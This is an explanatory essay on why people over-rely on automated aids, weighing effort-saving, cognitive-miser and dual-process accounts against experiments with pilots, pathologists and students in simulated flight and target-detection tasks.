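# Effort-saving and dual-process explanations of automation bias

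## What automation bias is, and what it means to say people save effort

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing other information. The aid may be an autopilot, a program that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, a satnav or a chatbot. Psychologists first studied the tendency among airline pilots in the early 1990s, and researchers have since reported it among radiologists, pathologists and medical students. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) adds the example of US Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003, who accepted the system's classification of two allied aircraft as threats and killed three airmen.

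Skitka's *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, defines two kinds of mistake that the bias leads to. An omission error means missing a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, a writer runs a spell-checker over a letter, sees no red underlining, and sends it with "form" where "from" should be. A commission error means following an aid's wrong advice although better information was available. For example, a driver follows the satnav into a street marked with a no-entry sign. Skitka's definition covers both the driver who never looked at the sign and the driver who saw it and turned anyway, although the two need quite different explanations.

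Jovchevski and colleagues speak of bias only where the person could reach the contrary evidence and recognise it as contrary. They accept that deferring to a machine can be rational when it far outperforms people at a task they cannot check. Most recent AI studies measure overreliance, meaning acceptance of an aid's output when it is wrong, which can occur without bias. If an aid is right 95 times in 100 and nobody can check it, a person who always accepts its answer will overrely five times in 100 without acting unreasonably. To show bias, a researcher also has to show that the person could have used verification (checking the output against independent information) and that it would have helped.

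One common explanation for why people don't use the evidence within their reach is that checking takes mental effort, and people save effort where they can. This explanation draws on several older ideas from economics and psychology, which are not all the same claim.

### Good-enough answers and stingy thinkers

Satisficing means stopping at the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Herbert Simon gave the procedure this name in 1956, a year after describing it in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. In his example, a person selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first that meets that price without knowing whether a better one would follow. The rational agent of traditional economics instead knows the options, attaches a value to every outcome and picks the best, but Simon saw no evidence that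 people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. Satisficing can save an enormous amount of work. In two chess positions that Simon tried, looking sixteen moves ahead would have meant considering about 10^24 legal variations, while searching for a merely good move meant considering fewer than 100.

An automated aid offers an answer before anyone has started to search. People who satisfice will accept that answer if it looks good enough, and search no further. But satisficing does not by itself imply automation bias. Simon thought that when satisfactory options are easy to find, people may either raise their standards or consider fewer options. A reliable aid makes satisfactory answers very easy to find, so its users might raise their standards or might stop looking at anything else. Only the second response looks like automation bias.

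The phrase "cognitive miser" comes from social psychology. Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor used it in their 1984 textbook *Social Cognition* for a person who uses no more mental effort than a task seems to require. One of their early experiments illustrates the idea. Observers watched the same conversation from different seats, and each tended to think the speaker they were facing had more influence over it, because they took whatever caught their eye as the cause.

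Looking back in *Social Cognition evolves*, Fiske and Taylor (2020) describe the original "cognitive miser" as a thinker who takes shortcuts to save scarce processing capacity. The word "miser" instead suggests someone who has capacity and is unwilling to use it. Fiske and Taylor recall that researchers deliberately left motivation out of the model to see how much a purely cognitive explanation could cover. A later model, the "motivated tactician", included motivation and described a thinker who takes shortcuts or thinks hard depending on the goal at hand. So when Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka applied the miser idea to automation in 1996, readers could already interpret it as a claim about what people are able to do or about what they care to do.

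People also differ in how much they like thinking. In *The need for cognition*, Cacioppo and Petty (1982) built a questionnaire to measure how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. They tested items on university faculty and assembly-line workers, expecting the faculty to score high and the workers low. According to Coelho, Hanel and Wolf (2018) in *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*, 34 of the 45 original items distinguished the two groups. Cacioppo, Petty and Chuan Feng Kao cut the scale to 18 items in 1984, and Coelho and colleagues later cut it to six. One of the 18 items measures whether respondents try to avoid situations likely to demand deep thought.

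Need for cognition is meant to measure willingness to think, not ability, and there is decent support for that reading. Lassiter, in the encyclopedia entry *Need for Cognition*, notes that low scorers can match the quality and quantity of high scorers' thinking when a situation strongly calls for it. But the measure is not fully separate from ability, since Cacioppo and Petty themselves found that scores rose with general intelligence. If high scorers resist a bad aid better than low scorers, this may be partly because they are better at the task, and researchers can't rule that out without measuring ability.

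### The bat, the ball and the two kinds of thinking

Working memory is the small mental store in which a person holds and manipulates information for the current task. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on that store. Experimenters increase load by making the task more complex or by adding a second one, such as remembering a string of digits. Load matters to automation bias because comparing an aid's advice with other evidence means keeping both in mind at once.

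Dual-process theories build on the same limit. They divide thinking into a fast, automatic kind, which many authors call System 1, and a slow, effortful kind, System 2. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) illustrates the difference with two tasks. You recognise your maths teacher at the classroom door instantly, even if you are tired or unwilling. To find the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places, you have to know a method and make the effort to carry it out.

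Frederick was more interested in a problem where both kinds of thinking have something to offer. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? For most people "10 cents" comes to mind at once. It is wrong. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10, and the pair would come to $1.20. To get the right answer, let the ball cost x cents. The bat then costs x + 100 cents, and since the two together cost 110,

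x + (x + 100) = 110, so 2x = 10 and x = 5.

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, which differ by exactly a dollar.

This is the first of three puzzles in Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, all designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American students. A third got none right, and 17% got all three. The best evidence that the wrong answer comes first is that people often crossed out 10 cents on their answer sheets and wrote 5, but never the reverse. People also did far better on a version with a banana and a bagel that cost 37 cents together and differ in price by 13 cents, where no tempting answer comes to mind and they have to calculate.

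An aid's wrong advice is like the answer "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem, except that it comes from outside: it stands unless somebody makes the effort to overturn it. This fits the account in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013), in which fast processes supply a default response and slower reasoning may or may not step in. But overturning "10 cents" takes one subtraction on numbers already in view, while checking an aid may mean opening another screen or knowing some medicine. Also, those who answered 10 cents guessed on average that 92% of people would solve the problem, compared with 62% among those who answered 5. They had apparently seen nothing that needed checking, which is a different failing from seeing the need and avoiding the work.

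Evans and Stanovich have also narrowed the theory. They now write of Type 1 and Type 2 processing, because "System 1" and "System 2" wrongly suggest exactly two systems in the brain. They define Type 2 processing as drawing on working memory and letting a person reason about a supposition while keeping it separate from what they believe. The two types also tend to differ in speed, consciousness and correctness, but those differences do not define them. (Critics dispute even this narrower version.) On this account, quickly accepting an aid's advice does not prove that the user relied on Type 1 processing. The user may have concluded after careful thought last month that the aid is usually right, and now accept its advice in half a second on that basis.

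### Cannot check, will not check, or not worth checking

Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), writing about how people handle persuasive messages, hold that people rely on mental shortcuts unless they are both motivated and able to think carefully. This explains a good deal of confusion in research on automation bias. People who lack either motivation or ability go along with the automated aid, so researchers who see someone accept bad advice can't tell which was missing.

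In heavy traffic in an unfamiliar city, the driver with the satnav may have no attention left for road signs. This illustrates the limited-capacity version of the effort-saving explanation, in which people accept the aid's output because they lack the spare capacity to check it. In the low-motivation version, the same driver is on an empty road and could easily read the signs but prefers not to make the effort. Or the driver may reckon that the satnav goes wrong once in 200 trips and that a wrong turn adds five minutes, so watching every sign would save only about a second and a half per trip and isn't worth the effort. This is the cost-benefit version, in which people check when they expect the gain to outweigh the effort and time it takes.

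Simon distinguished satisficing from the cost-benefit version of effort saving. If people knew how much effort it would take to find further options, and could weigh that against the payoff, they could work out the optimal amount of searching. Simon's central argument was that people generally do not know this. Someone who satisfices stops at a fixed standard because they cannot do the calculation. A cost-benefit account of automation bias requires people to know at least roughly how often the aid errs and how much effort a check would take, and whether they do is an empirical question.

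The three versions come apart when conditions change.

| What changes | Limited capacity (cannot) | Low motivation (will not) | Cost-benefit (not worth it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load rises | More bias, above all once working memory is full | Little change, unless load makes thinking more unpleasant | More bias, because attention spent on checking now costs the other task |
| Fatigue rises | More bias, because capacity falls | More bias, because effort feels worse | More bias, unless the stakes cover the extra cost |
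| People have more time | Less bias, if time was what they lacked | No change: the extra time goes unused | Less bias, because minutes are cheaper |
| Accuracy earns money | No change in people already at their limit | Less bias, once the pay outweighs the dislike of effort | Less bias, and more so as the reward grows |
| Need for cognition is higher | No difference between people of equal ability | Less bias, most of all when nothing else calls for thought | Less bias, because thinking costs these people less |
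| Checking becomes cheaper | Less bias only if the check takes less working memory | Less bias only if the check takes less thought | Less bias, whichever cost falls |

Some of these rows are much more useful than others. Fatigue hardly distinguishes the versions. Pay is a good test of limited capacity when it has an effect, since people who check more when money is at stake must have had capacity to spare. If payment changes nothing, people may have been at their limit, or the payment may have been too small to care about. Load is usually not a clean test, because a second task both fills working memory and gives people something else worth attending to. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single-task work such as interpreting heart traces. That counts against divided attention as a necessary cause, but not against limited capacity,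 since one hard task can fill working memory by itself.

The low-motivation and cost-benefit explanations are the hardest pair to tell apart, because low motivation could be described as a cost-benefit calculation in which the dislike of thinking outweighs nearly everything else. The useful experiments change how long a check takes without changing how much thinking it requires. If a quicker check of the same difficulty reduces bias, people were taking time into account, and reluctance to think doesn't fully explain the bias.

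Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that errors made under an unreasonable workload are not automation bias, because the person had no practical access to the contrary evidence. On that definition, the limited-capacity version can explain automation bias only where people are able to check but checking competes with other tasks for their attention.

### Results that would embarrass all three

People might follow an aid's wrong advice even when they have plenty of time, an easy task, the correct reading in plain view and a good reward for getting it right. They would have the capacity and motive to check, and checking would take almost no effort. A defender of the cost-benefit version could still say, perhaps correctly, that they saw no gain in checking because they thought the aid was infallible. But then their false belief about the aid would explain most of the error, and the defender should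 have to show that they held it, ideally by asking them beforehand.

Bias in people who did check would be even harder for an effort-saving explanation to account for. Jovchevski and colleagues call it strong automation bias when someone follows the aid after attending to evidence against it, and weak automation bias when someone follows it without looking at that evidence. Their example is a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, both unaided and with advice from an AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for a conflicting AI recommendation. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one 38 times. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

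Those pathologists had already done the work, so it is hard to see what effort they saved by discarding it. But they may have doubted themselves, and the experiment did not control for confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that whether trust is excessive depends on how good the system is, not on the user's self-confidence. This seems right as a definition of excessive trust, but it does less to explain why the experts switched, because an unsure expert who accepts a second opinion that was right 29 times in 67 is making a fairly ordinary misjudgment about whom to believe.

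Effort-saving explanations have one decent defence against this kind of evidence, which is that a person can look at a gauge without thinking about what it shows. Records of clicks or eye movements capture only the looking. In a 2010 review that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on whether people who make commission errors weigh the contrary information and discount it or never properly take it in. The defence fails when participants have to commit to their own answer before they see the aid's.

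In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, participants in a trust game studied another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate. Some then received advice to cooperate. Among those who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those whose advice was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. Following an expert's advice saves as much effort as following a machine's, so saving effort cannot explain the difference between the labels. The main rival explanations attribute automation bias to attention settling on whatever the aid points out, to trust in the machine's authority, or to shared responsibility, where people try less hard because the aid seems to be doing the job too.

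## Cockpit aids and the first effort-saving explanation

Researchers were studying how computers change pilots' decisions before anyone explained the change by people's tendency to save mental effort. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave each of 30 airline pilots one of three versions of a computer tool for routing a flight around bad weather. In the sketching version, pilots drew a route by clicking from one navigational point to the next, and the computer calculated fuel and arrival time. A second version also let pilots ask for the shortest route within set limits on turbulence and rain. The automatic version proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, but pilots could still draw their own.

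On the first simulated flight, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way. Four of the ten pilots who sketched routes drew them on both sides of the storm, and none of the other 20 did. Eighteen of those 20 took the computer's route, compared with two of the ten who sketched. This looks like effort saving, but it did no harm because the computer's route was reasonable. On the second flight, the computer helped. Four of the pilots who sketched chose a route that took about eight minutes longer and burned 3% more fuel. Three of the sketching group had never opened the wind map, so people evidently overlook available information even without an aid.

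The third flight was the real test, because the automatic version proposed a poor route between two severe Texas thunderstorms that might have merged. Four of the ten pilots with that version took it, as did three of the ten who could ask for a route and one of the ten who sketched. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, cite the experiment as showing that pilots given a poor plan explored fewer alternatives. That isn't quite what happened. The reduced exploration came on the first flight, where the plan was sound. On the third, nine of the ten automatic pilots worked out routes of more than one kind, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of the rest. The automatic group explored the most and still took the bad route most often. (The gap between four pilots and one is small. If the version made no difference, a gap that large would turn up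 about three times in ten.)

Several pilots in the automatic group made the same mistake. They looked at the computer's eastern route, worked out a western one, saw moderate turbulence near its end and rejected it for that reason alone. They then returned to the eastern route without considering what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

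Rejecting a plan for a single flaw saves effort because the pilot avoids comparing the routes on everything that matters. But these pilots had looked for alternatives, so they were not saving effort by skipping the search. One sketching pilot reached the same bad route by a similar shortcut, without any suggestion from the computer. Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow a label and put more weight on what each version led pilots to look at. On the first flight, pilots drawing a route leg by leg had to zoom in on the point where it turned towards the storm, and that close view prompted many to doubt the forecast. Most pilots who saw the finished route on a national map thought it looked fine.

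### The road of least effort

Kathleen Mosier worked on cockpit automation at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka was a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago. By 1996, social psychologists had catalogued many heuristics, rules of thumb that spare people the work of going through the evidence. In a chapter published that year, Mosier and Skitka applied this idea to automation, proposing that a computer's output could serve as another heuristic. They defined automation bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

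In this definition, "replacement" describes what people do, which is to rely on the cue instead of searching for information, and "heuristic" explains why they do it. Counting the pilots who obey a false alarm provides evidence of the replacement, but does not by itself show that they used a heuristic.

Besides the cognitive-miser hypothesis, Mosier and Skitka offered two others about the cause of automation bias. People may defer to the machine as an authority, or they may feel that they share responsibility with it and so try less hard, much as people clap less loudly in a crowd.

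These overlap more than the list suggests. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) quotes Skitka and her colleagues as writing that most people "take the road of least cognitive effort". It illustrates this attitude with the question of why anyone should bother to monitor the instruments when the computer will always be right. Someone who thinks that way saves effort because they believe the computer is always right, and if it were, not monitoring the instruments would be sensible. Support for the cognitive-miser hypothesis must therefore come from cases where people neglect a check that they themselves think necessary.

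### An engine fire that was not there

A simulator study that Mosier and Skitka published in 1998 with Susan Heers and Mark Burdick comes close to such a case. Professional pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco using displays very like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the crew-alerting system, which monitors the engines and displays warnings, falsely reported an engine fire. While preparing for the flight, the pilots had received a reminder that five other indicators could confirm a fire. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of them shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire after the flight, they answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

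Those answers show that the pilots considered shutting down an engine the riskier choice, so their error can't be defended as a low-risk precaution. They also knew what to check, so ignorance of the procedure doesn't explain it. It is unclear whether they skipped the check to save effort. They could have behaved the same way because the fire warning startled them, or because training had made responding to one a habit.

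When describing their decisions, the pilots were also likely to recall confirming signs that had never appeared. If the false memory formed afterwards, as they tried to make sense of their actions, it reveals little about the decision. But some pilots may have believed during the flight that they had seen those signs. They would not have been refusing to check, because they thought they already had the evidence.

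Aviation Today reports that in an older, separate study, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. The difference gives some idea of how much the technology contributed. It fits the cognitive-miser hypothesis, since the equipment did work that the paper checklist left to the crew. It also fits Layton and colleagues' explanation of their route-planning results, that people who do a task by hand encounter contrary evidence whether or not they feel like looking for it. The 1998 study had no unaided group, but later student experiments that Skitka reported for NASA included one.

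### Making people answer for their decisions

If pilots neglect checks to save effort, giving them a reason to make the effort should help. One such reason is accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's performance to someone. Philip Tetlock's experiments in the 1980s had found that accountability could reduce some biases and lead people to think in more complex ways.

In the 1998 study, assigned accountability made no significant difference to the pilots' performance. But when the researchers went back through the data, they found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Virtually everyone erred on the false engine fire, so the difference must have come mostly from the other events of the flight.

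Experiments outside the airlines had more favourable results. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested two groups of people in a simulated cockpit. Participants who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that accountability also improved performance in their student experiment. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later test in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were accountable.

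Airline pilots answer for their decisions every working day, so assigned accountability may have failed with the professionals because they already felt about as responsible as they ever would. If so, their response to the false fire suggests that a general sense of responsibility gives little protection against automation bias.

The pilots' double-checking is the best evidence that accountability works by raising effort, because it connects fewer errors with more work. But this is only a correlation, and careful pilots may both check more and feel more responsible without the feeling causing the checking. Accountable people might also redirect their effort without increasing it, for example by watching the gauges more closely and steering less precisely. Or they might want a decision they can defend, and following the computer is hard to defend when the other instruments disagreed. To separate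 these possibilities, a researcher would have to record what people looked at and whether their other tasks suffered.

The student results count against the limited-capacity version of effort saving, at least for tasks like these, just as an effect of payment would. But they don't favour the cognitive-miser hypothesis over diffusion of responsibility. If people make less effort because they share a job with a machine, making them answerable for the result should help in that case too.

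### The Army's attempt to put the causes together

Dzindolet and colleagues, working with the US Army Research Laboratory, incorporated Mosier and Skitka's three hypotheses into one framework that covers two opposite mistakes. Misuse is relying on an aid when one would do better without it, and disuse is ignoring an aid when one would do better with it. The cognitive-miser hypothesis could not explain disuse, because overruling an aid saves no effort.

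The framework treats the three hypotheses as three kinds of process. The cognitive process is automation bias itself, in which people use an answer as a shortcut when it arrives before they have decided. Dzindolet and colleagues would expect people to use another person's answer in the same way, so this process is not specific to machines. In the social process, people compare how reliable they think the aid is with how reliable they think they are.

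The motivational process determines how hard people work. Dzindolet and colleagues took it from James Shepperd's theory of why people slack off in groups, in which effort depends on

- whether people think their effort is needed for the team to succeed;
- whether they think the team's success will bring a good outcome;
- whether that outcome is worth more to them than the work costs.

More tasks, fatigue and boredom increase the effort required, while rewards and penalties make the outcome more important. This is an early cost-benefit version of the effort-saving explanation, although it appears in the framework under diffusion of responsibility rather than the cognitive miser.

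The framework's evidence about effort includes a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, in which people monitored an automated system during a flight simulation. They relied on it too much when they also had two manual tasks, but not when monitoring was their only task. The framework predicts this result, but the limited-capacity version explains it equally well, as is usual when tasks are added.

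The predictions about rewards are less clear. Dzindolet and colleagues expect a valuable reward to make people do the task themselves, which will sometimes lead to disuse. A page later, they predict that larger rewards would have reduced disuse in their own experiments. Both can happen, because a motivated person may put more work into the task or into judging whether the aid is better at it. The framework treats effort as a single quantity and gives no way to predict where people will direct it. Dzindolet and colleagues had not varied the rewards, so later experiments would have to test whether paying people for accuracy reduces bias.

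### Looking for soldiers, before and after the computer's answer

The framework's claim that the timing of an aid's answer matters is based on two sets of experiments. In both, students viewed about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma, each for about three-quarters of a second. About half the slides contained a soldier, often camouflaged.

In the first set, a computer program called a contrast detector displayed "present" or "absent" before the students answered. It was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The students then had as long as they liked to answer. Their probability of error was .27 when the detector was wrong and .13 when it was right, regardless of the detector's overall accuracy. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that people were more likely to misuse the aid than to disuse it.

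That conclusion is too strong. Anyone who gives an aid some weight will make more errors when it is wrong, including someone who gives it exactly the right weight. It also matters how often each kind of error can occur. Take the detector that was right 90% of the time, and treat the two figures as ordinary error rates, which is only roughly correct because they come from a signal-detection analysis. Over 200 slides,

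errors made by rejecting correct advice = 180 × .13 ≈ 23

errors made by accepting wrong advice = 20 × .27 ≈ 5.

With the best detector, the students would have made about 28 or 29 errors in all, while somebody who accepted every verdict would have made 20, so the larger problem was too little reliance. With the 60% detector, they would have made more errors by accepting wrong advice (about 22) than by rejecting correct advice (about 16). The students seem to have treated a good detector and a poor one much alike, which does look like a failure of judgment.

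The students had unlimited time to answer, but the slide was gone by then, so they could check the verdict only against their memory of a brief glimpse. The study therefore also doesn't test how people check when they aren't rushed. Accepting the verdict saved the students only the small effort of searching their memory, although some may have looked less carefully at the slides because they knew help was coming.

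In the other set of experiments, students gave their own answer and rated their confidence before they saw the detector's verdict. After the last slide, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly picked slides. Even among those who had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues in 1999, 67% ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had. In 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and Dawe also reported a bias towards self-reliance from three experiments with nearly 275 students.

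These students initially expected the detector to do better than a person. Before working with it, one group predicted that it would make about 14 errors in 200 slides, while another group predicted about 46 for a human helper. Their reasons for choosing themselves had more to do with trust and fairness than with low initial expectations of the machine. In one experiment, 23% said they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves. Some said their earnings should depend on their own performance, including 44% of those paired with a human helper and 17% of those paired with the detector.

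Effort saving explains part of the contrast between the two sets. When the verdict comes first, accepting it spares people some thought. When it comes after they have answered, they have already done the work, so they no longer have that reason to rely on the aid. With no effort to save, people should choose whichever record would earn more coupons. For students who knew that the detector had done far better, that was the detector's record, yet most of them gave up money to be judged on their own answers. Explaining that choice requires a positive preference for one's own judgment, which no version of the effort-saving explanation includes.

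The comparison also changed how reliance was measured, in addition to the order. The first set measured it slide by slide, while the second measured it by a single choice of which finished set of answers would count. A student might well accept the detector's help on a doubtful slide and still refuse to be paid based on its answers. A better test would use the same slides in both conditions and let students in the second revise each answer after seeing the detector's verdict. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment could do this, and committing to an answer first did not reliably protect them from bad advice.

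## A simulated flight task with reliable gauges in view

The first of the five student experiments in Skitka's report to NASA tested whether people miss more events with an automated aid than without one. That experiment became the journal article *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999).

### Eight flights and a hundred events

Eighty undergraduates worked alone at a desktop computer, using NASA software that imitates the steering and monitoring of an airliner. The screen had four parts. At the top right, a target circle drifted, and the student used a joystick to keep it lined up with the symbol for their own aircraft. This tracking task ran continuously and needed the most constant attention. At the bottom right, a pink square moved across a map, and each time it reached a red or blue triangle, the student pressed a matching button to simulate reporting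 a position by radio. The bottom left held a set of gauges. When one gauge went into its red zone, the student pressed the button for that gauge. When three did so together, the student pressed a reset button. A gauge went back to normal after ten seconds, and a student who had not responded by then had missed the event.

The top left was for messages from an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and gave the student instructions for handling them. Only half the students had the aid.

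After two practice runs, each student flew eight flights of 8 minutes and 20 seconds. Together the flights contained 100 events, an average of one every 40 seconds. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others, so it was right on 88. Skitka counts it as 94% reliable at announcing events and 94% reliable in its directives. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right. Afterwards, everyone in the aided group recalled that the gauges were accurate.

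The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events. The unaided students missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, a difference of about one and a half standard deviations. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

The NASA report also gives the aided group an accuracy of 65% on the six unannounced events, which doesn't fit. Students who missed 2.44 of six caught 3.56, or 59%. Aviation Today's account of the journal article has the aided group missing 41% of these events and the unaided group 3%, and gives 65% as the rate at which students followed wrong directives. Those figures match the averages, so the 65% in the NASA report is probably the commission error rate in the wrong place. The report's totals point the same way:

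| Correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.08 | 6.01 |
| Total | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka reports the totals and the figures for the 88 events. The aided group's other two figures are six minus its average errors, and the column then adds up exactly. The unaided group's 6.01 is its total minus its other figures, which means that, allowing for rounding, the unaided students handled all six events correctly where they had no directive to follow.

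Over all 100 events, the students with the aid got five more right than those without it. The aid gained them about 11 correct responses where it worked and lost them about 6 where it failed. According to the abstract of the 1999 article, the unaided students outperformed those with the aid, but this is true only of the events that the aid got wrong. A student who decided the aid was worth having would have been correct, which makes it harder to call all of the aided students' reliance a bias.

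Skitka notes that the aided group performed almost exactly as well as the aid itself, scoring 88.67 against the aid's 88. The match is a coincidence and doesn't show that the students simply followed the aid. They caught more than half of the unannounced events and resisted a third of the wrong directives, but lost about five points on events that the aid had handled correctly.

### Looking for the saved effort

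The experiment is a demanding test of the effort-saving explanation because checking took so little effort. The students didn't have to open another window or know anything about aircraft. The gauges showing the right answer were a few inches away on a 14-inch monitor, and the students had practised reading them.

These results fit poorly with the limited-capacity version. The unaided students did the same tracking task and noticed 97% of the six critical events, without tracking significantly worse than the aided students. People from the same pool evidently had enough capacity to steer and watch the gauges together. Reading the aid's messages could have used up the capacity the aided students needed for the gauges, but there was no message to read on the unannounced events.

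The aided students did no better than the unaided group on the tracking task, and in the questionnaire the two groups rated the work as equally difficult and reported trying equally hard. If the aided students had capacity and chose not to use it, the effort they saved ought to show up somewhere, but it appears in neither measure.

This is only weak evidence against the low-motivation version, because the questionnaire measured effort poorly. Its three questions about effort were whether students had tried on every trial to track better, to respond faster at the triangles and to respond faster to the gauges. A student who ignored the gauges, waited for a message and then hit the button as fast as possible could truthfully agree with all three. None of the questions was about how closely the student had watched the gauges. Each student had also tried only one form of the task, so they had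 nothing to compare it with.

The students' beliefs about the aid count against the cost-benefit version. On average, they thought it announced about 81% of events and gave correct directives about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for both. The cost-benefit version predicts that someone who thinks nearly one directive in five is wrong will check the gauges when that takes only a glance. However, the students gave these estimates after the last flight and may have trusted the aid more at the start. They also took part for course credit, and Skitka describes no penalty for pressing a wrong button. If they cared very little about accuracy, even a glance might not have been worth the effort, but this explanation is hard to distinguish from the low-motivation version.

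Skitka also correlated the aided students' errors with their answers to the questionnaire:

| Questionnaire answer | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tried hard | .22 | .05 |
| Thought the aid made them more accurate | .44 | .59 |
| Used the aid to off-load responsibility | .44 | .66 |
| Estimated share of events the aid missed | −.32 | −.28 |
| Estimated share of wrong directives | −.35 | −.44 |

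Neither reported effort nor the estimated share of missed events correlated significantly with errors. The other correlations in the table were significant. Students who followed more wrong directives also tended to find the task easy, which is further evidence against overload.

Skitka finds these results "somewhat contradictory" because the students who thought the aid most reliable seemed to make the fewest errors, yet also found it less helpful. But the last two rows measure how often students thought the aid failed, so a negative correlation there means that students who thought it failed more often made fewer errors. Unless the rows are mislabelled, the results are consistent, because the students who thought better of the aid made more errors throughout.

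It is less clear what caused what. Checking the gauges may have shaped students' opinions of the aid, since a student who watches them will catch the aid's mistakes and think less of it, while one who never looks has little reason to doubt it. The strongest correlation, .66, is with agreement that the aid "allowed me to off-load responsibility for gauge events". This seems to favour the hypothesis that people share responsibility with the machine over the cognitive-miser hypothesis, but a student who merely wanted to do less work could also agree with that statement.

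### Ordering people to check

In the second experiment, Skitka tried to get people to check. The 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, flew four simulated flights with the same software. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. In each pair, one student operated the controls as the pilot. The other helped watch the screen while doing two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

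The students received one of three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map. A second group learned that they must check every directive. A third group also had to check every directive, but first learned about omission and commission errors and people's tendency to rely too much on such aids. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each directive.

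Students who had been told that they could check followed an average of 3.84 wrong directives out of six. Those ordered to check followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. Those who were also given the explanation followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. The word "Verify" made no difference. It appeared with right and wrong directives alike, so it didn't indicate when checking would help, and students could learn to ignore it.

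People who can't check shouldn't improve when someone describes their mistake, so this result also counts against the limited-capacity version. It fits the cost-benefit version fairly well, because a description of the errors shows what there is to gain by checking, which an order doesn't. But the description may also have worked as plain instruction. A student who has heard about commission errors knows what to look for and where, without caring any more about the result or finding the effort any less unpleasant. The effect was also limited, since the best-trained group still obeyed 43% of the wrong directives.

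Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six in every condition. Effort may explain the difference. To catch a wrong directive, a student has to look at one gauge when the aid gives the directive, whereas catching an unannounced event requires checking the gauges and the map throughout the flight, nearly always to find nothing wrong. If people weigh the effort of checking, constant monitoring should be much harder to instil. It would also be harder for people whose attention follows whatever changes on the screen, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

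Surprisingly, the second crew member made no difference either. If a pilot and an equally watchful partner each missed 31% of unannounced events independently, both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time, leaving 0.6 of the six events undetected instead of 1.85. The co-pilots may have left the watching to the pilot, as people often do in groups, or the multiplication task may have kept them too busy. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version of this experiment, again links automation bias to people's preference for the least effort. However, the experiment did not measure effort, and co-pilots who left the watching to the pilot would fit the hypothesis of shared responsibility just as well.

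### Engines, oil pressure and a reactor

A student who presses the wrong button on the aid's advice may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked, seen that it disagreed, and believed the aid anyway. Skitka calls the first "short-circuited analysis" and the second discounting, and button presses can't distinguish them. The remaining three experiments dropped the flight task and showed people both readings, so they didn't have to look for either one. People should still prefer the computer if they discount gauges, but the preference should disappear if they only fail to look at them.

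In the first of these experiments, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engined airliner, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Before going on, each student had to state correctly what the computer recommended and what the gauges indicated. They then chose which engine to shut down 18 times, covering every combination of how often the computer was right (50%, 80% or 90%), how often the gauges were right (the same three levels) and whether an airport was close by or far away.

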